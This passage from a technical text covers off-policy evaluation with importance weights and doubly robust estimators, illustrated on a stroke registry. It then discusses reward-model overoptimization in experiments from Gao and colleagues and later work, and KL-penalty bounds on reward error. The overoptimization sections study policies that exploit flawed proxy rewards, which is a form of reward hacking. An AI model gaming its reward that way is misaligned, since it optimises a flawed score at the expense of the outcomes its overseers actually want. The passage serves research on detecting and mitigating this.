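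In an exact evaluation, this adjustment could not change the comparison. The prediction depends only on a patient's condition at admission, so subtracting it lowers the value of both policies by the same amount. A constant added to every score for a prompt drops out of the advantage for the same reason. The fall therefore suggests that FQE's model had attributed some effects of severity to the treatments. Part of the fall may have a simpler cause, because Rhee retrained the policy on the adjusted reward, which also left out a separate penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery.

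### Propensity scores and a weight of a quadrillion

Importance weights could have provided a check on FQE, but they require the probability that a doctor would choose each treatment. Nobody recorded those probabilities, so an analyst has to estimate them. With two treatments, the quantity to estimate is the propensity score, the probability that a patient with characteristics $x$ receives the treatment:

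$$e(x) = P(T = 1 \mid X = x).$$

A treated patient with a propensity score of 0.05 stands in for 20 similar patients, so an analysis of what would happen if everyone received the treatment gives that patient a weight of $1/0.05 = 20$. The reasoning needs two assumptions. One is unconfoundedness, which means that the recorded characteristics account for everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. The other is overlap, also called positivity, which D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, write as $0 < e(x) < 1$. Most modern estimators need the stronger condition of strict overlap,

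$$\eta \le e(x) \le 1-\eta,$$

for some fixed $\eta$ above zero, which keeps every weight below $1/\eta$.

The usual check compares a histogram of the treated patients' propensity scores with one of the untreated patients' scores. Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021), in *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, divide the scores into 100 bins and test for bins that contain patients from only one group. They distinguish fundamental violations, where some rule prevents a treatment, from practical ones, where the treatment is possible but the sample contains too few cases. More data of the same kind can fix only practical violations.

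In the stroke registry, doctors prescribed statins to 90% of patients. 22% of patients had a statin propensity between 0.1 and 0.9, and the other 78% were above 0.9. For most patients, then, the data contain very few similar people who went without a statin.

The weights for the full policy, each the product of the ratios for the two decisions, were much worse. In the analysis with the standard reward, the ESS was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, and the largest weight was $9.8\times10^{14}$. Rhee attributes this mainly to patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, for whom the learned policy recommended an anticoagulant alone much more often than doctors did.

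Poor overlap cannot fully explain a weight of that size. Correct weights average 1 under the old policy, so the probability of a weight of $c$ or more is at most $1/c$. The chance that any of the 44,894 patients would have a correct weight as large as $9.8\times10^{14}$ is therefore below one in 20 billion. The estimated probabilities behind that weight must be badly wrong, so the ESS of 93.6 reflects errors in the propensity model as well as real differences between the policies. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends checking that the mean weight is close to 1, which would reveal the problem immediately because this one patient would raise the mean to at least 22 billion.

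A plot of the weights on a logarithmic scale would also show such values, but it would not explain them. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) argues that an analyst also needs to know what kinds of patients and decisions receive the large weights. In the registry, the pattern of anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation gives a clinician something to judge.

### Where the 10% rule comes from

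Rhee's evaluation checklist requires an effective sample size of at least 10% of the sample before anyone relies on importance weights, and cites Kang and Schafer's *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2007) for this threshold. That paper does not discuss effective sample size. Its only rule of thumb is that tests and confidence intervals begin to deteriorate when an estimate's bias exceeds about 40% of its standard deviation.

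The 10% threshold also has no obvious theoretical basis. It requires an ESS of 10 for 100 patients but 4,489 for 44,894, which are very different amounts of evidence. It would be better to check whether the ESS is large enough to detect the effect under study. The patients' Rankin scores have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, or about 0.28 in reward. An ESS of 93.6 therefore gives a standard error of roughly $0.28/\sqrt{93.6} = 0.029$, about four times the claimed advantage of 0.0069. If the ESS had just reached 10%, the standard error would have been about 0.004, and the 95% interval would still have extended about 0.008 on either side of the estimate, more than the claimed advantage. Rhee was right to reject the weighted estimate, but a study could pass the 10% rule and still be unable to detect an effect of this size.

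### What trimming does to the question

The standard remedy for poor overlap is trimming, in which the analyst discards patients whose propensity scores fall outside a range such as 0.1 to 0.9. Ghosh and Cruz Cortés (2018), in *A Gaussian process framework for overlap and causal effect estimation*, write the result as an average effect over the remaining patients only. Because the analyst estimates the propensity scores, the data also determine which patients remain.

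Rhee estimated the effect of statins by fitting separate outcome models for patients with and without them and averaging the difference in the models' predictions. With the severity-adjusted outcome, the estimated benefit was 0.0088 for all patients and 0.0029 after trimming to the 9,900 with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. Extrapolation may have inflated the larger figure, or statins may help less in patients whose doctors were in real doubt about prescribing them. The trimmed estimate cannot separate these explanations because it applies only to those patients. D'Amour and colleagues note that trimming generally changes the quantity being estimated unless the treatment effect is the same for everyone.

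Overlap weights are a smoother alternative. They weight treated patients by $1-e(x)$ and untreated patients by $e(x)$, so no weight exceeds 1. The resulting estimate applies to a population in which each kind of patient counts in proportion to $e(x)(1-e(x))$. A patient with a propensity of 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one with a propensity of 0.99.

The same methods work on responses. If the "treatment" is generation by the new policy instead of the old one, overlap weighting replaces an old response's weight $w$ with $w/(1+w)$. The table shows each method's estimate for the three-response example, after dividing by the sum of the weights. In that example, the old policy averages 0.6 and the new one 1.3.

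| Method | Share of response C in the policy evaluated | Estimated average score | ESS fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 50% | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Clip weights at 2 | 29% | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Overlap weights | 21% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Discard weights above 2 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.82 |

Every remedy, including tempering the weights (raising them to a power below 1), increases the ESS fraction by evaluating a policy that produces C less often than the new policy does. Discarding the large weight removes C and gives the old policy's average, so the analysis would show no improvement. This matters most when the purpose of the evaluation is to study the new policy's unusual behaviour. *DOLCE* (2025) makes this objection to trimming and truncation. Kang and Schafer similarly advise against removing cases with large weights, because those cases provide the best available information about the missing ones.

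### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator combines importance weights with an outcome model. Let $\hat q(x,y)$ be the model's prediction of the reward for choice $y$ in situation $x$. The estimator starts from the average prediction under the new policy and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}\big[\hat q(x_i,y)\big] + \hat w_i\,\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

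Jiang and Li's method applies the same correction at each step of a sequence of decisions.

Write $q$ for the true expected reward and $w$ for the correct weight, and suppose that the analyst fitted both models on separate data. The outcome model's average error under the new policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(\hat q-q)]$, and the correction term removes $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\hat w(\hat q-q)]$ of it. The remaining bias is

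$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J_{\text{DR}}]-J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(\hat w-w)(q-\hat q)\big].$$

Each term in the bias is the error in the weight multiplied by the error in the predicted reward. The bias is zero if either model is exactly right, which is why statisticians call the estimator doubly robust. If both errors are small, their product is even smaller.

That protection disappears when the errors in the weights are large. Kang and Schafer simulated a population with a true mean of 210 in which about half of the outcomes were missing. They gave the analyst only transformed versions of the original variables, which made both the outcome model and the weighting model slightly wrong. The fitted values still had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models. Over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people, the root-mean-square error was 1.7 for the outcome model alone, 12 for weighting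 alone, and 157 for the doubly robust estimator. When at least one model was correct, the doubly robust error was below 1.8. A few enormous weights caused much of the error, but the doubly robust estimator's median error was also worse, at 5.3 against 1.15 for the outcome model.

Critics replied that the example favoured the outcome model, which performed poorly when they reversed the roles of observed and missing cases. Kang and Schafer, in their *Rejoinder* (2007), denied that they wanted analysts to rely on outcome models uncritically. They liked two discussants' compromise of using weights for moderate propensities and model predictions for small ones.

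Clipping leads to a similar compromise. If the weights are correct but the analyst limits them to a maximum of $c$, the bias becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\max(w-c,\,0)\,(\hat q-q)\big].$$

The estimator now depends on the outcome model for the part of each weight above the limit. Suppose again that the model predicts 2 for response C when the truth is 0. The predicted average under the new policy is then 1.3, while the true average is 0.3. The correction lowers the estimate to 0.3 with the full weight of 5, but only to 0.9 with a limit of 2, which leaves 60% of the model's error.

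Rhee capped the weights for the stroke data at 10 and compared a weighted doubly robust estimate with FQE, accepting a difference of up to 0.02. With the standard reward, the two estimates of the policy's advantage differed by 0.055, eight times the advantage. With the severity-adjusted reward, they differed by 0.007, which was within the limit.

The pass is much less informative than the failure. A threshold of 0.02 is nearly three times the original advantage, and 0.007 is twice the adjusted one, so the methods could meet the standard while disagreeing about whether the policy helps. The ESS with the adjusted reward was still only 2.5%. Clipping also makes agreement easier to reach, because much of the doubly robust estimate then comes from an outcome model, and FQE is an outcome model too. The stronger evidence against the claimed benefit is that it shrank after the adjustment for severity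 and that a direct analysis found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes.

### Why more information makes overlap harder

Recording more patient characteristics makes unconfoundedness more plausible, since fewer influences on the doctor's treatment choice go unrecorded. It also makes that choice easier to predict, which pushes propensity scores towards 0 and 1. D'Amour and colleagues worked out how severe this conflict is.

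Suppose that treated and untreated patients are equally common. Strict overlap then limits the ratio of the two groups' probability densities to the range from $\eta/(1-\eta)$ to $(1-\eta)/\eta$, which is 1/9 to 9 for $\eta = 0.1$. This caps the divergences between the groups:

$$\text{KL} \le (1-2\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}, \qquad \chi^2 \le \frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)} - 4.$$

For $\eta = 0.1$ the limits are 1.76 nats and 7.1, however many characteristics the analyst records. The total KL divergence is the sum of what each characteristic adds to the ones before it. Rhee's learned policy used 421 characteristics for each patient, so the average contribution can be at most 0.004 nats. If the characteristics are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the groups' means can differ by at most 0.13 on average. With 10,000 characteristics, they can differ by at most 0.027 on average.

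Overlap can survive in high dimension if treatment depends on only a few of the characteristics or on a simple summary of them. Without such structure, small differences accumulate until the groups are easy to tell apart, and trimming discards a large share of the patients. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of patients with propensities between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ is at most the error rate of the best possible classifier divided by $\eta$. If a classifier can predict treatment with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of patients have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. For covariates that follow a Gaussian process, Ghosh and Cruz Cortés show that, in the limit, the two groups' distributions either share the same support or separate completely.

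### What carries over to language models

Language models avoid two of the registry's difficulties. A doctor may react to something that never enters the record, but a language model's response depends only on the prompt and random sampling, so there are no hidden confounders if the log contains the full prompt. The model also assigns a probability to every token, so no separate propensity model is needed. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) restricts a language model's output to five dose levels for each of two treatments and computes the exact probability of each of the 25 combinations. The clinicians' probabilities still have to be estimated, whereas in a comparison of two language models, both models' probabilities can be computed.

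In practice the computed probabilities can still be wrong. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five language-model policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. One was a clone of the policy that generated the logged responses, so all its weights should have been 1 and its ESS fraction should have been 100%. Its ESS fraction was 26%.

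Overlap is no easier to achieve with a language model. Its final step, the softmax function, gives every token a probability above zero, so every response is possible and positivity technically holds, even for a response with a probability of $10^{-40}$. Wolf and colleagues would call such a low probability a practical violation rather than a fundamental one, but no feasible amount of data would fix it.

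The high-dimensional result applies directly if we treat each token as a characteristic and the policy that wrote the response as the treatment. Sequence weights can stay between 1/9 and 9 only if the KL divergence over the whole response is at most 1.76 nats, however long the response is. At 0.005 nats per token, a response passes that limit after about 350 tokens. In the earlier example of 100 coin-like tokens, the best classifier identifies the policy 98% of the time, and fewer than 6% of responses have weights between 1/9 and 9.

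Landesberg and Narayan smoothed their weights until the ESS fraction rose from below 1% to above 80%, yet the weighted estimates ranked pairs of policies correctly 47% of the time, no better than chance. They attribute the failure to poor coverage, because for policies that differed meaningfully from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of logged responses fell in the region typical of the new policy. Poor coverage can't fully explain the failure, since by their formula even 19% coverage only about doubles the minimum standard error. Uneven weights within the region and errors in the computed probabilities probably contributed too.

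Doubly robust estimates have the same problem with text as with patients. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates the value of best-of-$n$ sampling on 3,973 school mathematics problems. The ESS falls to about 25 at $n = 256$ and 10 at $n = 512$, fairly close to the 31 and 16 given by the exact best-of-$n$ formula. At 512, only 0.5% of the problems have any weight, so the outcome model determines the doubly robust estimate for nearly all of them. When doubly robust estimates were used to choose $n$, raising the maximum from 256 to 512 roughly doubled the remaining harm, from 0.12 to 0.24 in one setting. The harm stayed close to zero when plain weighting was used instead.

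Unlike Rhee, a developer can generate new responses and score them. In Landesberg and Narayan's comparison, an AI judge calibrated on a small set of more expensive labels ranked 94% of policy pairs correctly when it scored fresh responses. Adding the logged data through a doubly robust estimator did not improve on this. But the calibration came from the logged policy's responses, and it did not hold for every new policy. For one designed to be unhelpful, the calibrated judge's scores were too high by 0.31 on average.

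## Learned reward against gold reward in OpenAI's scaling experiment

To measure how a reward model's accuracy changes as the policy moves away from the label policy, researchers need the true reward at many distances, and collecting enough human labels for that is expensive. In an experiment at OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of people. Many later measurements of overoptimization followed the design of their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

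### A reward model in place of people

They called the substitute the gold reward model. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from a policy that had learned only by imitation, and always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons without labelling noise. They set aside 10% for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy, and used the gold model only to measure the results.

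Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy score with best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, and with PPO. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty. The researchers set the initial policy's average score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1, so a gold gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the proxy scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but that answer's gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000, it scored an answer about potholes highest, and the gold score was 0.55. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and the gold model is fallible too, since it rated the pothole answer above "A sponge".

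### Two curves and their peaks

Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed smooth curves. The formulas use the distance $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\text{new},\text{old})}$, where the old policy is the initial one, which is also the label policy here:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A larger $\alpha$ means faster gains, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier decline.

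For best-of-$n$, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gain peaks at $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ when $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. (One of the paper's captions mistakenly gives this distance as the maximum score.) The gain returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times its KL divergence.

For PPO, the slope of the gold reward is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so the reward peaks at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$, where the gain is $\beta d$. The gain falls back to zero at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta)$, which is $e$ times the distance at the peak and $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL divergence there.

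Gao and colleagues plot their fitted coefficients but do not list the values, so this example uses round numbers only to illustrate the formulas.

| | Best-of-$n$ ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$) | PPO ($\alpha = 0.45$, $\beta = 0.15$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold gain at 4 nats | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 nats ($n \approx 150$) | 55 nats |
| Gold gain at the peak | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| KL divergence when the gain is back to zero | 16 nats ($n \approx$ 24 million) | 403 nats |

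Hardly anyone will draw 24 million responses to one prompt, so a best-of-$n$ user is unlikely to lose the whole gain, but a PPO run can lose it quite easily. Without a penalty, the PPO policy's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By the PPO formula, a run that peaks after 1,000 steps would lose all its gain by about step 2,700.

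The best-of-$n$ law has the stronger evidence. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and then found that the gold reward still followed it up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. This extends $d$ only modestly, from 2.4 to 3.2, but overlap falls sharply. The proxies' training comparisons contained 180,000 responses, which have an effective sample size of about 360 for estimating the average under best-of-1,000 and about 6 for best-of-60,000. At that distance, a proxy's scores depend almost entirely on how well it generalises from more ordinary responses.

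The PPO law is less secure. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small drifts, but the finite-slope alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. They also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. The laws therefore describe the gold reward but offer no reliable way to infer it from the proxy reward, the only one of the two that a developer can see.

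### Larger reward models, more comparisons and larger policies

Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards. For best-of-$n$, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For PPO, a single $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. Because the position of the PPO peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, a small change in $\beta$ moves the peak far. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.15 to 0.12 moves the peak from 55 to 245 nats and raises the gain at the peak from 1.1 to 1.9. A 20% error in a fitted coefficient would shift the predicted peak just as far.

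With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A model that assigns equal probability to both responses in every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. Averaged across sizes, validation loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same comparisons, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but the coefficients did not follow a simple formula in the number of comparisons. There was weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whether they reach that loss through size or data.

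Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and size mattered less than they expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same.

### Why one KL limit does not fit every run

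Two of the findings suggest that there is no fixed number of nats up to which a policy is safe, even for a single reward model.

PPO reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimisation. A KL limit chosen for one method therefore doesn't suit the other, because best-of-$n$ reaches its peak gold reward at a much lower KL divergence than PPO. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak.

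KL divergence measures every change in the policy's output distribution, including changes that don't affect reward. Suppose a long response has 50 places where two spellings are equally good, and the initial policy chooses each spelling with equal probability. A policy that always uses the first spelling has a KL divergence of $50\ln 2$, or about 35 nats, from the initial policy, but its responses are no better or worse. A small change that targets the reward can alter it a great deal with a much smaller KL divergence.

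Gao and colleagues also varied the coefficient of the KL penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalised run that settled at 20 nats had about the same gold reward as an unpenalised run had when it passed 20 nats. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. It determined where on the gold-reward curve the policy settled but did not raise the curve, so it helps only if the developer already knows roughly where the peak is.

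The penalised runs also had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised runs at the same KL divergence. A developer comparing them on proxy reward would prefer the penalised runs, although their gold rewards were about the same.

Gao and colleagues warn that the early-stopping result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". They used mostly default settings for PPO, including the usual clipping range of 0.2. Clipping also indirectly slows the drift from the initial policy, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on that drift. Gao and colleagues did not know why.

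### How a rarely compared response gets a high score

The laws describe the fall in gold reward but do not explain it. Ordinary noise in the proxy isn't enough. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both have normal distributions with a mean of 0. A response with proxy score $s$ then has an expected gold score of

$$s\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(\text{gold})}{\text{Var}(\text{gold})+\text{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

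If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy reward is also a gain in gold reward. Stronger selection still raises the gold reward, but more slowly than the proxy reward. The gold reward can fall only if the errors are distributed differently among the responses that the policy moves towards.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how this can happen with three responses. The first has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The data set compares the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. The 1,000 comparisons fix the difference between the first two scores quite accurately. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison. If it wins, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the third score rises, and no other comparison pulls the score back. Training to convergence would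 raise the third score without limit, and a policy that maximises the learned reward would always choose the third response.

In the other 73% of cases, the third response gets a score that is far too low, which does little harm because the policy should avoid that response anyway. Overestimates are more harmful because optimisation moves the policy towards responses with inflated scores. If ten responses like the third are each compared once with the best one, there is a 96% chance that at least one wins by luck, and one is enough to shift the policy towards a bad response.

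Zhu and colleagues prove that for any data set of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem in which the reward model's expected loss becomes arbitrarily large with a probability of at least 0.09. In their construction, each of the $n$ comparisons has a $1/n$ chance of involving the rare response. The chance that exactly one does is about 0.37, and the chance that the rare response then wins is 0.27, so both happen with a probability of just under 0.10.

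The argument also suggests why developers often train reward models for only one pass through the data. Rare responses have little influence until training has had time to fit them. If all scores start equal, a single gradient step changes each response's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the example, the first response would typically have 462 more wins than losses, while the third could have only one more.

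Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing, which keeps this protection over several passes. After each pass, it replaces every label with a mixture of the old label and the model's current prediction. Labels for rarely compared pairs drift towards 50–50 before the scores have moved far. Zhu and colleagues tested the method with a 6-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 125 million to 3 billion parameters. With ordinarily trained proxies, PPO began to overoptimize within a few thousand steps, whereas with proxies trained on smoothed labels, the gold reward kept rising.

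Lucky wins can't explain the original OpenAI result, because the labels there had no noise. Even with clean labels, a small reward model has to score unfamiliar responses by features that usually accompany quality. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers that are too long. They expected failures of this kind to account for most of the decline. Zhu and colleagues accept that bias may contribute alongside the variance they analyse.

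### Reward model ensembles

If an overestimate depends on random details of training, other reward models may not share it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, each with different random starting values for the output layer and a different data order. They compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

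Suppose response C in the earlier example has a true score of 0, and five reward models give it 2.4, 2.2, 2.0, 1.9 and 0. The mean is 1.7, the uncertainty-weighted score with a multiplier of 0.5 is 1.3, and the minimum is 0. The minimum works here because one model is accurate. None of the three methods can detect a mistake that all five models make, which can easily happen when the models share data and pretraining.

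Coste and colleagues followed the gold-reward design with open models. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some experiments, they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. For best-of-$n$, neither the ensemble's minimum score nor its uncertainty-weighted score showed overoptimization up to $n = 12{,}500$, or 8.4 nats. The mean score did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

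PPO was harder to control, and some runs went beyond 150 nats. The two conservative methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which had no noticeable downside. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to keep the gold score from declining, and its final gold score was much lower. We would expect this from the early-stopping finding, because a penalty strong enough to prevent any decline under a poor reward model also prevents much of the available gain. The ensemble improved the reward itself, so the policy could safely move further.

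### The same experiment with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the formula for data size that the original experiment lacked. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached for $n$ up to 8,192. Across data sizes, this peak gain closely followed $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a formula in $\log M$, 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. The pattern persisted when they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

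The formula comes from a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with a KL budget of $K$ nats can then gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so about $2pM$ of them are relevant. The best of $m$ normally distributed scores is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. The comparisons say nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The useful KL budget therefore grows with $\log M$, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

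This helps in judging how slowly the limit moves, but it does not give the limit's value for a particular run. A real reward model learns about one response from comparisons of others, which the simple model rules out. Aouad and colleagues also increased $M$ by raising the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so part of the gain may come from more varied prompts. They simulated KL-regularised training by reweighting sampled responses and did not train a policy. Their results make a sharp threshold at 2,000 comparisons unlikely, since the smooth formula already fits from 600. The older threshold may have depended on the weaker models or the training setup, and Gao and colleagues suspected that part of the pattern was an artefact.

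Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. Their proxies are language models that compare two stories and pick the better one. They used online direct preference optimization (DPO), which samples pairs of responses from the current policy and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, measured against a frozen reference policy. The gold model has 32 billion parameters, the proxies 0.6 to 14 billion, and the policies up to 8 billion.

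Larger reward models still helped when they were larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that give only a verdict, increasing the judge from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters raised the peak gold Elo rating, which is based on pairwise wins, from 1,488 to 1,719. The gains were less regular for judges that write out their reasoning first.

Validation accuracy was a poor guide to performance in training. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, yet the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the gap. But even within one training run, a reasoning judge saved at 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version at 82.3%. These results weigh against a tentative hypothesis from 2022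 that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) offers a plausible reason: the outcome of training depends on the proxy's accuracy among the best responses, which contribute little to an average over ordinary ones.

It is still unclear whether larger policies overoptimize sooner. Using reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues found that the gold rating of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, while a 4-billion-parameter one peaked around step 320 and smaller ones near the end of training. This may not contradict the OpenAI result, because Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence rather than by training step. A larger policy could peak at an earlier step because it drifts faster from its starting point.

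Over the range that Raychev and colleagues tested, a lower DPO coefficient, which restrains the policy less, gave better results. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 and the smoothed KL divergence at the peak from about 0.06 to 0.89 nats. These policies had probably not drifted far enough for further drift to do harm, so the result does not identify a safe limit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same kind of degradation in DPO runs that reach high KL divergence, even in versions that train no separate reward model.

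The KL figures from this experiment also measure distance from the reference policy, whereas judging the reward model requires distance from its training data. The proxy reward models were trained on pairs of stories that people had posted on Reddit, while the reference policy is a language model. A policy can therefore stay within one nat of the reference and still write stories very unlike those in the training pairs.

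All these experiments measure success by agreement with the gold model. In the 2023 published version of their paper, Gao and colleagues add that this design gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Raychev and colleagues' largest proxy is almost half the size of their gold model and belongs to the same Qwen3 family. In one of their highly rated runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. They also had a different, larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the stories from training with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

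## What a KL penalty guarantees about reward error

One purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy where the reward model's scores are accurate. In the gold-reward experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping, but those experiments don't establish a general limit on the reward error at a given distance. Several theorems address that limit, and the protection they establish ranges from strong to none, depending on what they assume about the errors.

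### A bound on the average error

Let $e(x,y)$ be the learned score minus the true score, and let the old policy be the label policy. The error in the new policy's average reward is the average of $e$ over its responses. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound this error in two steps. Importance weights turn it into an average over the label policy's responses, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the errors:

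$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e^2]} = \varepsilon\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\text{new},\text{old})}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the distribution its training responses came from. Tang and colleagues call the factor $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ a coverage coefficient. It equals 1 divided by the square root of the ESS fraction, so at an ESS fraction of 1% the average error can be up to ten times $\varepsilon$.

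In the three-response example, suppose the reward model scores response C 0.4 too high and the other two correctly. Its root-mean-square error under the old policy is $\sqrt{0.1\times 0.4^2} = 0.126$, and the coverage coefficient is $\sqrt{2.805} = 1.67$. Their product, 0.21, is the bound on the average error under the new policy. The actual average error is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

The two numbers are close because the error falls on the response with the largest weight. If response A had all the error instead, with the same root-mean-square size, its score would be wrong by 0.18 and the new average by only 0.04. The bound would still be 0.21, so a large bound does not imply a large error. However, optimisation tends to produce the unfavourable case, where the error falls on heavily weighted responses. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective has weights proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$,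 where $r$ is the learned score, so it gives overrated responses more weight than their true scores warrant.

A constant error does no harm in training, because it cancels out of every advantage. The harm depends on how much the average error changes between the old policy and the new one. By the same argument, that change is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the standard deviation of the errors. In the example, the limit is 0.161 and the actual change is 0.160.

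### How many nats the bound allows

Suppose the training error is 0.05 and a developer can tolerate an error of 0.2 in the average reward. The coverage coefficient can then be as high as 0.2/0.05 = 4, which corresponds to a second moment of 4² = 16 and an ESS fraction of about 6%. If the log ratios follow a normal distribution, the second moment is $e^{2\text{KL}}$, so the policy can drift by up to $\tfrac12\ln 16 = 1.39$ nats of KL. Best-of-$n$ sampling reaches roughly the same second moment at $n = 31$, where the KL is about 2.5 nats.

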